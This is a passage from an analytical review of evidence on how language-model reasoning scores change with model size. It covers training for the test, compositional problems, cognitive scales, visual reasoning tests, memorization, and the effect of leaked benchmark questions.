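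Training on test-like text could still contribute to the slope. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that models with more compute may also have trained on more of this text, since larger training sets are likely to contain more of it. This can't fully explain the slope within Pythia or Llama 2, where models of every size were trained on the same number of tokens. But a larger model might gain more from the same text, and the regression can't detect this because it assumes newer models have the same lead at every level of compute.

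The available evidence points against this view. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a test in which Meta added training questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems, to the last phase of pretraining. The 8B model's scores on held-out questions rose by 24.0% and 6.4% respectively, while the 405B model's gains were negligible. Meta explains that the large model can work out what a task requires from the prompt, so it doesn't need training on similar questions. The large model probably also had less room to improve, at least on GSM8K.

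*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found a similar pattern for instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The study gave models 20 attempts at each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Instruction tuning raised the score of a 3B Llama 3 model from 29.0% to 67.2%, but above 70B parameters, base models did about as well as tuned ones. With 20 attempts, large models score close to the maximum on easy tests, which hides some differences, but the small model's 38-point gain is still large.

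If small models gain more than large ones from training on the test's task, then part of a large model's lead on an unfamiliar test reflects how quickly it adapts to the task. Scores within a model family can then rise more steeply with size before this training than after it. In the Pythia family, scores rose less steeply before it than after. In both cases, testing models as released can be a poor guide to how much size helps once they have all been trained on the task.

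The best scores attainable after post-training rise with pretraining compute, so compute still matters when every developer prepares for the test as well as it can. In *Prescriptive Scaling*, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the best attainable scores at a given compute changed as methods improved between mid-2024 and early 2025. They hardly changed on four of six benchmarks, including GPQA and MuSR. They kept rising on the hardest MATH problems, so developers were getting better results in mathematics from the same pretraining compute, through either more practice or better teaching.

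### Practice or learning

The mathematics result has another possible explanation. The newer models may have learned to reason through word problems from their pretraining data, and the older models may have learned the same thing from 600,000 examples, which would also have made the scores converge. The experiment shows that the newer models' lead on GSM8K is easy to reproduce, but not what that lead consists of.

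Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their method to what happened after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where the high altitude favoured runners who had trained in similar conditions. The organizers allowed everyone to train at altitude instead of banning it, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. The comparison weakens the sceptical reading, because preparing for one event can make a runner better in general.

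The researchers also tested the same models on five harder benchmarks without collecting new practice material, which gives some indication of how far the practice explanation extends. They used the mathematics-trained models for MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, and the models trained on multiple-choice questions for the other four. Those four include BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

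| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before practice | Difference after practice | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

A public leaderboard's creators chose GPQA and MuSR as tests that were unlikely to have leaked. Newer models still led on both, but the lead disappeared after practice. Keeping test questions secret evidently doesn't stop developers from preparing models for that kind of question.

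On MATH Level 5, about four-fifths of the lead remained. The researchers suggest that the practice material was a poor match for the test, which has far more equations written in LaTeX, a typesetting code. Results on MMLU-Pro give this explanation some support. When the researchers cut its questions to four options, the format the models had practised, the remaining difference fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. They did no such check for MATH. MATH scores were also very low, with only about 16 points between the best and worst models, so a lead of 1.3 points is relatively large. That lead could well reflect a real gain in mathematics.

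Even after a perfect adjustment for training for the test, the models would still be answering a familiar type of question, so their scores can't show whether a larger model's advantage would carry over to a problem that needs a different method.

### Rankings after equal training

Unequal training for the tests also makes benchmarks rank models differently, as *Train-before-Test* showed. Zhang and colleagues took 61 models of up to 14B parameters and fine-tuned each one separately on the training questions for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

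Kendall's τ measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs that the benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. After equal training, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that agreement between two benchmarks rose from about 76% of model pairs to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

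After the extra training, a single general factor, like the one Ruan and colleagues found, explained more of the variation in scores. The first principal component accounted for 70% of the variation before the training and 86% after it. Among Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%. Models with more pretraining compute also score higher on this component. Some of the separate "mathematics" and "coding" components in earlier studies may therefore reflect differences in what developers trained their models on.

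Fine-tuning might create the agreement by making the models more alike. To test this, the researchers ranked the models on how well they predicted text from 2025, written after all of them had been released. For base models, this ranking, made before any fine-tuning, agreed well with the benchmark rankings made after it (τ = 0.78). Practice for benchmarks would not help much in predicting new encyclopedia articles, so the common factor seems to have existed before fine-tuning. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51).

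These results are weaker evidence about reasoning than about language models in general. Only two of the 24 benchmarks test mathematics, and most are multiple choice. The researchers also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. This was sensible, but it favours tests on which the method works.

### Reasoning models and recent base models

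The adjustment is harder for reasoning models because the choice of fine-tuning data matters more. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one 1.5B model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A comparison based on only one of these datasets could easily favour the wrong model.

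The researchers replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage trains the model on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it what a response should look like. The second trains it on the benchmark's questions without the answers. The model attempts each question 32 times, and the training rewards attempts that reach the most common answer. Because this could overfit the model to the test, they trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

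Several research groups gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B extra training in reasoning, and by their published figures, the resulting models beat the original by an average of 27 points. The difference almost vanished after Wang and Heckel gave all of the models the same preparation. The effect was larger for a 3B Llama model, which scored 0.6% on MATH-500 as released, while a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 50.0%. After equal preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%.

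This partly answers the objection that practice teaches a real skill. The Llama model was given one correct answer and no worked solutions, so most of the 40 points must have come from ability it already had. Rewarding agreement can make a model's reasoning more reliable, but it is unlikely to teach the model much new mathematics.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, still kept its lead, so later training can evidently add something that practice on the test doesn't. Responses were also limited to 3,072 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model and may have hidden gains that depend on longer responses. Because the experiments compared models of the same size, they measured the effect of later training, not of parameter count. They do show that a curve of scores against model size could be misleading if a developer had given only its larger models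 this kind of training.

Some developers now compare their own base models with competitors' after fine-tuning all of them on the same data. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that scores on tests such as MMLU correlate only weakly with how well models later do on HealthBench, which grades open-ended answers to health questions. *No Second Run* (2026), an account of training a 30-billion-parameter model called 801-30B-A3B, likewise reports that the ranking of models by base score doesn't hold after later training. Its developers therefore fine-tuned 801 and its competitors on identical data. In this case the order stayed the same, with 801 ahead of Qwen3-30B-A3B and behind the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Differences between recent model families can therefore remain after the same fine-tuning.

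It is less clear that the fine-tuning made the models equally prepared. The adjustment assumes that a model which has already had plenty of practice gains nothing from more, so the others can catch up. The pretraining data for 801 included 134 billion tokens of agentic material, mostly records of AI agents working through software tasks, while the fine-tuning used about 6 billion tokens. A model without the earlier practice might need far more fine-tuning than that to catch up, in which case its lower score would still partly reflect a lack of preparation.

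## The view that size helps some kinds of reasoning and not others

On a third view, reasoning is a collection of abilities that improve at different rates as models get larger. A larger model might become much better at using the result of one step in the next, but hardly better at noticing that a question is misleading. The first two views treat reasoning as a single ability, which larger models either have more of or only seem to. If abilities improve unevenly, neither a general improvement in reasoning nor a closer fit to the tests would describe all the results.

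A model family's scores can grow unequally on different tests even if only one ability is improving, so unequal growth does not establish that size helps some kinds of reasoning and not others. Suppose two tests follow Ho and colleagues' formula, score = σ(α(C − D)), with a slope α of 2 for both and a difficulty D of 1 for one and 3 for the other. If a family's capability C rises from 1 to 2, its score rises from 50% to 88% on the easier test and from 2% to 12% on the harder one. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* suggests that difficulty also explains much of the disagreement over whether models can reason. Some benchmarks need only basic problem-solving and others need advanced logic, so both sides are partly right.

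Evidence that the abilities are separate has to be stronger. It could show that one model beats another on one type of problem but loses to it on a second, or that a model still does worse on one type of problem after accounting for difficulty.

### Two problems in a row

One way to allow for difficulty is to build a hard problem out of two easy ones. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, did this with GSM8K and called the result Compositional GSM. They linked pairs of problems by replacing a number in the second with X, the answer to the first. In one pair, the first problem says that a third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands and two thirds of those are female, and asks how many female Scottish unicorns there are. In the second, Peter's locker holds X cubic inches, which is a quarter of the size of Zack's, which is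 half the size of Timothy's. The model has to find the size of Timothy's locker. (X is 6, so the answer is 48.)

Suppose a model solves a share S₁ of the first problems and S₂ of the second when it sees them separately. If its errors are independent, it should solve S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. A model that gets 90% on each set should get 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% on the pairs. If it gets only 60%, it falls 21 points short, and the extra length of the problem doesn't explain this because the multiplication already allows for it.

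| Family | Smaller or cheaper model | Shortfall | Larger or dearer model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8B | 27.5 points | 70B | 4.9 points |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 37.3 | 27B | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7B | 21.9 | 72B | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 | GPT-4o | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Flash | 11.3 | Pro | 5.8 |

The first three rows compare models by parameter count, and the last two compare them by price. In all five, the smaller or cheaper model fell further short. The models differed much less on single problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more than 80% of the competition problems in MATH but less than 60% of the chained grade-school problems.

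Leaked answers are probably not the main cause. Most models did about as well on the original problems as on the second problems, in which the researchers had changed a number. Instead, some models made mistakes on the first problem that they didn't make when it stood alone, such as skipping a step required by the word "each". Models also often got the first problem right and then failed the second. In a check on four Llama and Gemma models, putting an unrelated problem before the second one did little harm, so the difficulty seems to come from having to use the earlier answer.

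The results on chained problems look like good evidence that chaining is a separate ability that improves with size, even when scores on single problems are already high. They also fit the view that scores reflect training for the test. Instruction tuning raised the score of Llama 3 8B by 25.1 points on GSM8K but by only 12.6 on the chained problems. The gain on chained problems should have been larger. If the chance of solving a pair is the product of the chances of solving each problem, a model that goes from 55% to 80% on single problems should go from about 30% to 64% on pairs. For the 70B model, the gains were 8.6 and 19.0 points, which is closer to what this calculation predicts. The two Gemma models showed a similar contrast, though Mistral's larger model did not. Tuning seems to have taught the small models much that worked only on problems in the familiar form.

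Hosseini and colleagues also produced this kind of overfitting in a larger model. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on solutions to GSM8K's training problems. For the first 100 steps, scores rose on both single GSM8K problems and chained ones. By 400 steps, the GSM8K score had risen further but the chained score had dropped.

All six base models had shortfalls between 4.9 and 11.3 points, and in each of the three families the smaller base model had the smaller shortfall. This doesn't show that small base models are better at chaining, because a low score on single problems limits how large the shortfall can be. A model that solves 30% of single problems has an expected score of 9% on pairs, so it can't fall short by more than 9 points. Still, since the base models don't show the steady improvement with size seen in the table, that improvement is a finding about models after later training and can't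 be attributed to parameter count alone.

The form of the answer also matters. Llama 3 8B solved 69% more of the chained problems when it wrote a short Python program instead of explaining its steps in words, while the 70B model solved only 2% more. The program computes the first answer in one function and passes it to the next, which handles some of the bookkeeping for the model. So the 8B model could already do much of the reasoning, and its results in words understated its ability.

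Hosseini and colleagues cite an earlier study of GPT-3, which found that the shortfall on chained questions did not shrink as the model grew. They don't explain why their own result differs, and the difference may come from the questions, the training or the range of model sizes.

### Eighteen scales instead of one

Compositional GSM tests a single ability, while Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure many at once in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks from 0 to 5 on each of 18 kinds of demand. Eleven of the demands are cognitive, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.

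A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. To separate the scales, the researchers estimated success at, for example, level 3 of logical reasoning only from questions on which no other demand was above 3. Each model's profile depends only on its own answers, unlike Ruan and colleagues' components, which depend on which other models are in the table.

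The 15 models included two families with several known sizes, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The second is a set of reasoning models based on Qwen, called "distilled Qwen" below. The last column of the table below is calculated from the accuracies to adjust for the unequal steps in size.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Gain per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 21.6% | |
| Llama 3B | 37.8% | 10.2 points |
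| Llama 11B | 46.3% | 4.5 |
| Llama 90B | 64.5% | 6.0 |
| Llama 405B | 68.3% | 1.8 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.3% | |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 9.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.8% | 14.3 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 74.8% | 4.2 |

The ability scores generally rise with model size, but on nearly all 18 scales the largest model scores little higher than the second-largest. So the abilities don't divide neatly into some that keep improving with size and others that stay flat.

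Scores on the five knowledge scales depend mostly on model size, while quantitative and logical reasoning, learning and abstraction, picking out relevant information, and understanding other minds all improve markedly in reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues saw these improvements even in the distilled 7B model, although small and distilled models do poorly on knowledge. This reversal is hard to explain if a single ability underlies all the scores. Spatial reasoning was an exception, since the small distilled models did badly on it, and the researchers suspect that it needs both size and reasoning at length.

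This comparison doesn't separate the effects of better reasoning and longer reasoning. The other models also worked step by step, because the prompts asked them to, but most could write only 2,000 tokens per answer, while the reasoning models could write up to 16,384. Some of the reasoning models' advantage may therefore come from extra computation while answering.

Weakness on one scale can also lower a model's score on another. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of a question at level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences. A model that is excellent at the first and very poor at the second will probably fail the question, which will lower its formal-science score. In the same way, a small model that lacks some fact can lose points for logical reasoning. Since knowledge grows with size,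 this would make reasoning seem to depend on size more than it does.

The levelling off at the top is also less certain than it looks. The 405B model comes from an earlier release than the other Llama models, so their training recipes differ slightly. No question is rated above 5, so the ability scores of very strong models are based on questions that are fairly easy for them. *Tracking AI progress* compared 21 models by release date instead of size and found that the best scores rose steadily in every group of scales, with no sign of a plateau. Both findings can be true, because newer models differ from older ones in much more than parameter count.

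### Conservation of quantity

Of the tests in this debate, one of physical understanding shows the least change in scores as models get larger. The psychologist Jean Piaget asked children whether an amount of water changes when someone pours it into a glass of a different shape. He called the understanding that it doesn't "conservation". In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 112 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on such tasks. They filmed 192 scenes in which a number, length, volume or size stays the same while its appearance changes, and 192 matching control scenes in which the quantity does change. The models received a few frames from each video and chose among three answers, such as "the same", "more in the upper row" and "more in the lower row".

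Across models from 1B to 76B parameters, the logarithm of size explained almost none of the variation in accuracy on the conservation tasks (R² = 0.019) and somewhat more on the controls (R² = 0.239). People got 98% right overall, while the models got between about 20% and 69%.

The first figure alone does not establish that size fails to improve this ability, because a model can get every conservation task right by always answering "the same", and many of the models tended to give that answer. When the researchers replaced the frames with blank images, the models answered "the same" in 71 to 86% of cases, depending on the type of task the frames had come from. Models that did better on the conservation tasks also tended to do worse on the controls (r = −0.51). When both answers in a matched pair had to be right, 82 of the 112 models scored below 10%, while random guessing would give 11%.

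The conservation score therefore mixes understanding with a habit of answering "the same". If larger models detect changes better and also have less of this habit, the first effect would raise their conservation scores, the second would lower them, and both would raise their control scores. Conservation scores would then stay flat as model size increases, while control scores would rise. Luo and colleagues think that larger models are mainly more inclined to answer that something has changed, without understanding the scene any better. But that shift alone should have lowered the larger models' conservation scores, which had almost no relation to size.

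A low R² can also occur when the slope isn't flat, because R² reflects how widely the models scatter around the line. These models came from many developers, and Ruan and colleagues showed for text that families can differ a great deal at the same scale. A pooled R² can therefore be close to zero even if every family improves with scale. Separate growth curves for each family would be more informative.

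The models may also be failing to see what happened, in which case the results are weak evidence about reasoning. Showing them more frames did not reliably help. The researchers examined one 7B model closely and found that when it wrongly answered "the same", it tended to give more attention to the first frame and less to the later ones. A larger language model would not necessarily fix that. The results also don't fit the idea of separate abilities especially well, because scores on the conservation test correlated substantially with scores on all nine other visual benchmarks the researchers checked.

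### Counting with a decoy

*DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did more to separate seeing from reasoning. Each of its 1,586 images contains something that suggests a wrong count. One shows six bottles in packaging printed with the number 24, and others have mirrors that seem to double the objects. The models answered each question with and without a cue such as "Ignore numbers written in the image", which states a rule but doesn't reveal the answer. If the cue helps, the model could see and count well enough but hadn't applied the rule unprompted.

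The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 with the same image processing and settings. These are the results for the smallest and the largest.

| | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without a cue | 14.1% | 19.4% |
| Gave the decoy without a cue | 43.8% | 50.7% |
| Other errors without a cue | 42.2% | 29.9% |
| Correct with a cue | 22.9% | 32.7% |
| Gain from the cue | 8.84 points | 13.35 points |

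The 27B model made far fewer ordinary miscounts than the 4B model, but it chose the decoy more often. We would expect this if size improves counting more than it improves the choice of what to count. The larger model was still more accurate without a cue, and its advantage was greater when the question stated the rule.

The gain from the cue in percentage points grew by half between the small model and the large one, mostly because the large model's scores are in a range where the same change in odds produces a larger change in percentage. The cue multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8 for the small model and 2.0 for the large one (0.60 and 0.71 in log-odds). The increase in points over the whole range of model sizes is still unlikely to be chance (95% interval 2.8 to 6.3 points), but the change between 9B and 27B was too small to distinguish from zero.

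How the researchers chose the images could also widen the gap. They kept only images on which three frontier models had all failed without a cue. This lowers the uncued scores of any model that makes the same mistakes as those three, but does not directly lower its cued scores. If the 27B model resembles the frontier models more than the 4B model does, this selection alone would make its gap larger.

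The cue might also help by clearing up an ambiguous question, since it isn't obvious whether a reflected apple counts as an apple. Changing "are there" to "are visible" raised one Gemini model's score by nearly seven points, so wording accounts for some of the errors, though it is unlikely to account for most of them. When the researchers put the questions into everyday situations that made the purpose clear, accuracy hardly improved overall. A general instruction to count carefully gave at most a fifth of the benefit of the matching cue. In crowded scenes, where a model may estimate instead of counting, even the matching cue added less than two points on average, probably because the limit there is perception.

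Of the two visual tests, DecoyCount is better evidence that some abilities improve more with size than others, because it compares models of different sizes within one family and measures two abilities on the same images. However, the effect is modest, and the test was designed to induce mistakes.

### Small models with known training data

When larger commercial models improve at some kinds of reasoning but not others, the difference could always be due to what was in their training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on artificial data, so that they know exactly which facts each model has seen.

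*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests two kinds of reasoning in models trained on relations between invented entities. In a composition problem, the model has to follow two relations in a row, as when someone who knows that Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father infers that Alice is Carol's grandmother. In an analogy problem, two sets of entities have the same pattern of relations, and the model must name the counterpart of an entity whose match it has never seen. Comparing the sun's place in the solar system to the proton's in an atom is a similar task. The researchers withheld the test combinations from training, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

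During training, the models memorized the facts first, then learned composition, and finally analogy. Composition improved consistently as the models grew, but analogy did not. Models with a width of 64 (the number of values that represent each token) almost never learned analogy. Models with widths of 128 and 256 did better, but at 512 it became harder to learn again. Whether analogy appears to improve or worsen with size therefore depends on the range of widths a study tests.

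The researchers first trained every model with the same settings, and deeper models, which have more layers of processing, also did worse at analogy. The deeper models recovered once the researchers adjusted the learning rate, which controls how large each training update is. The drop at large widths might have a similar cause. The measurement is also coarse. If the comparison used the paper's default settings, each run withheld one of its ten pairs of counterparts and tested analogy on that pair alone, and the reported results average three runs. The experiment shows that analogy is harder to train than composition, but it is much weaker evidence that size itself hinders analogy.

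*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) finds that the dimension in which a model grows matters. The models in the study read a list of facts and if-then rules and decide whether another statement follows. For example, given facts A and B and the rules "if A and B, then C" and "if C, then D", a solver can derive C in one round and D in the next. The models learned to answer either by writing out the derivation or by giving a verdict immediately. They trained on problems that needed up to six rounds.

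Vompa and Tammet found that a network with eight layers was less accurate when it gave an immediate verdict than when it wrote out a derivation. As they increased the number of layers to 128, the difference disappeared for problems of up to six rounds, even those built differently from the training set. On longer problems, writing out the steps remained better. Extra width is an inefficient substitute for layers because each layer can build on the results of the one before, so a deeper network can carry out more steps in sequence. In the worst case, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a network with a fixed number of layers would need its width to grow faster than any power of the problem's size.

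These results depended on special training. The researchers added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers to discourage shortcuts. Training on both kinds of response also raised the accuracy of immediate verdicts by about 19 points in one set of tests with eight-layer models. Ordinary pretraining includes neither the paired problems nor this combined training, so a large language model with many layers may not have learned to use its layers this way.

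The experiments show that two kinds of reasoning can respond differently to size when leaked answers are impossible, but these networks are too unlike a model trained on trillions of words to show how large the difference is in practice. Sun and colleagues also found that gains from fine-tuning differed by type of problem, which is consistent with the experiments, though their study varied training and not size. The result on layers probably matters most when a model answers without writing out its steps, because a model that writes them out can take more steps than it has layers. Developers usually make larger models both wider and deeper, so plotting performance against parameter count can't show whether width or depth produced the gain.

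## Whether larger models gain more from having seen the test questions

Whether leaked test questions can make scores rise with model size depends on how much models of different sizes memorize from the same text and how much of that they retain through the rest of training.

### Measuring what a model has memorized

The usual test for memorization is to give a model the beginning of a text from its training data and check whether the model continues it word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) applied this test to GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 825 gigabytes of text. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, always choosing the most probable next token, reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

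Each tenfold increase in model size raised the memorized share of sampled passages by 19 percentage points. The sample deliberately over-represents repeated passages; the 6B model memorized at least 1% of its whole training set. Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, and the share they reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of repetitions. The 6B model completed 33% of the sampled passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one, so a test with short prompts will miss much of what a model has memorized.

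A larger model might complete more passages simply because it predicts text better. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models of similar sizes, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while the 1.3B GPT-Neo model completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models didn't complete a greater share than smaller ones, so larger GPT-Neo models completed more because they had memorized more.

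*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found a similar rise in memorization with model size in newer families, though the rate varied widely between families and more capable models did not always memorize more. According to *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), the amount a model can memorize depends mainly on its parameter count, and larger models also memorize faster.

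None of this shows how much a leak raises a benchmark score, because a model may reproduce a question it could have solved anyway. To measure that, researchers have to put some test questions in the training data and leave comparable ones out.

### Planting test questions at several sizes

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch on data with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, inserted at random points. They withheld another 10,000 questions. Each model in the table below was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio for using training compute efficiently.

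| Model | Accuracy on withheld questions | Inserted 4 times | Inserted 12 times | Inserted 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350M | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774M | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6B | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Accuracy on withheld questions rose by 10 points from the smallest model to the largest. On questions inserted four times it rose by 19, so the contaminated scores alone would make the improvement from size look about twice as large as it was. Scores on questions inserted 144 times showed almost no improvement with size, because even the smallest model had memorized nearly all of them.

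Larger models also have fewer wrong answers for a leak to correct. A fairer measure is the share of otherwise missed questions that the leak turns into correct answers:

m = (score with the leak − score without it) / (1 − score without it)

With four copies, m was 10% for the 124M model, 20% for the 350M, 31% for the 774M and 32% for the 1.6B. The effect of size was clearer when every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens. Four copies then inflated the score by 5 points for the 124M model and 20 points for the 1.6B.

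In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in machine translation with models of 1B and 8B parameters. They inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies of the test sentences, either 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training or spread evenly between 30% and 90%. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. When the training data contained the sentences together with their translations, scores rose by up to about 9 points in the 1B model and 30 in the 8B model. On average, the inflation was 2.5 times as large in the 8B model. Very little of the increase came from better translation, since gains on the following year's test were up to 26 points smaller. The factor of 2.5 is rough, because the researchers used only one random starting point and data order, and a one-point difference in BLEU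 doesn't reflect the same difference in quality at every score.

Larger models also need fewer copies of a text to memorize it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained 1B and 8B models in pairs, one with planted texts and one without, and repeated the planted texts up to 256 times. At the same number of copies, the 8B model memorized more on every task. Among models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks. Planting questions hardly improved accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark, and slightly reduced it on WinoGrande.

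That seems to conflict with the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, in which accuracy also rose on unseen MuSR questions, even when reworded test items made up only 5% of the fine-tuning data. The results likely differ because test questions were a much smaller share of the training data in Hubble. All of its planted texts, including the test questions and other material, made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, which is probably too little to teach a model the task.

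Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, extended the method to problems where the model has to write out a solution. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to scores, while about 100 raised them sharply. At any given number of copies, the larger models gained more, even though the copies were a much smaller part of their training data. By the paper's token counts, 100 copies were about a fifth of the data for the 34M model and 2% for the 344M one.

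When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero at every model size, so the models had learned no mathematics they could use elsewhere. But because models this small can't solve MATH problems at all without a leak, the experiment can't show how a leak affects a model that already reasons well.

One recent result doesn't fit the pattern. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B on tasks that can't be solved by reasoning. The model sees a code and four options, and only the fine-tuning data reveal which option belongs to that code. Exposure raised Gemma's accuracy more on database tasks (10.7 points, versus 3.2 for Mistral) but Mistral's more on Python tasks (7.2 points, versus 4.3 for Gemma). The two models come from different developers, and Singh also used different settings for how strongly the fine-tuning affected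 each one. The result is a good reason not to assume that the larger of any two models gains more from a leak, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size within a model family.

Stable rankings don't rule out an effect of size either. Within a model family, a leak that helps the largest model most will leave the order unchanged but make scores rise more steeply with size. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calibrated its method on 74 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, so its controlled models were all the same size.

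### How later training washes out a leak

Models also forget test questions they have seen. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions early in the training of a 124M-parameter model, then continued training on new text. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. When the researchers instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped partway, so new text seems to be important for forgetting.

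They then tested this on OLMo-7B by inserting four copies of four benchmarks partway through its pretraining. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. The 7B model needed about 5.9 times as many tokens as a 1B version to forget as much, and it also has about 5.9 times as many parameters.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, the direct contribution of an update made t steps earlier has shrunk to about

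exp(−λγt)

With weight decay λ = 0.1 and an average learning rate γ of 0.0003, about 5% of a training update's contribution to the weights remains after 100,000 steps. Models in the experiments forgot faster than this. Bordt and colleagues infer that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

Forgetting can create a difference between model sizes. Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, which is 14 times the Chinchilla amount for the 7B model but only 1.4 times for the 70B. If forgetting slows in proportion to size, as it did in OLMo, the 70B model could retain leaked test questions that the 7B model had forgotten. The same may be true of the translation experiment, where 325 billion tokens were about 16 times the Chinchilla amount for the 1B model but only twice the Chinchilla amount for the 8B.

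Schaeffer and colleagues conclude instead that larger models lose the benefit of a leak more readily. Extra training on new text made a 34M-parameter model worse at predicting the test solutions only if it had seen at least 32 copies of them, whereas a single copy was enough for a 93M-parameter model. This could equally mean that the larger model had learned enough from one copy to have something to forget. The larger model also received more new text, because the researchers scaled the amount to model size.

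The timing of a leak matters too. In Hubble, 1B models exposed to the planted texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end. Kocyigit and colleagues found that copies spread throughout training inflated final scores the most, even more than copies inserted near the end. In Hubble, however, late insertion led to more memorization than even spacing. Either way, a few early exposures are the least worrying kind of leak. A popular benchmark is more likely to appear repeatedly, in discussions, code repositories and collections of practice problems.

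Leaked test questions can still do harm when training sets are large. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that when four public base models were prompted with examples from 20 benchmarks, some wrote out other test items in full, including the answers.

### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

The best-known recent dispute about memorized test questions began in 2025, when researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama models gained little or got worse.

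In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had seen the test questions. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often each model reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
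| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
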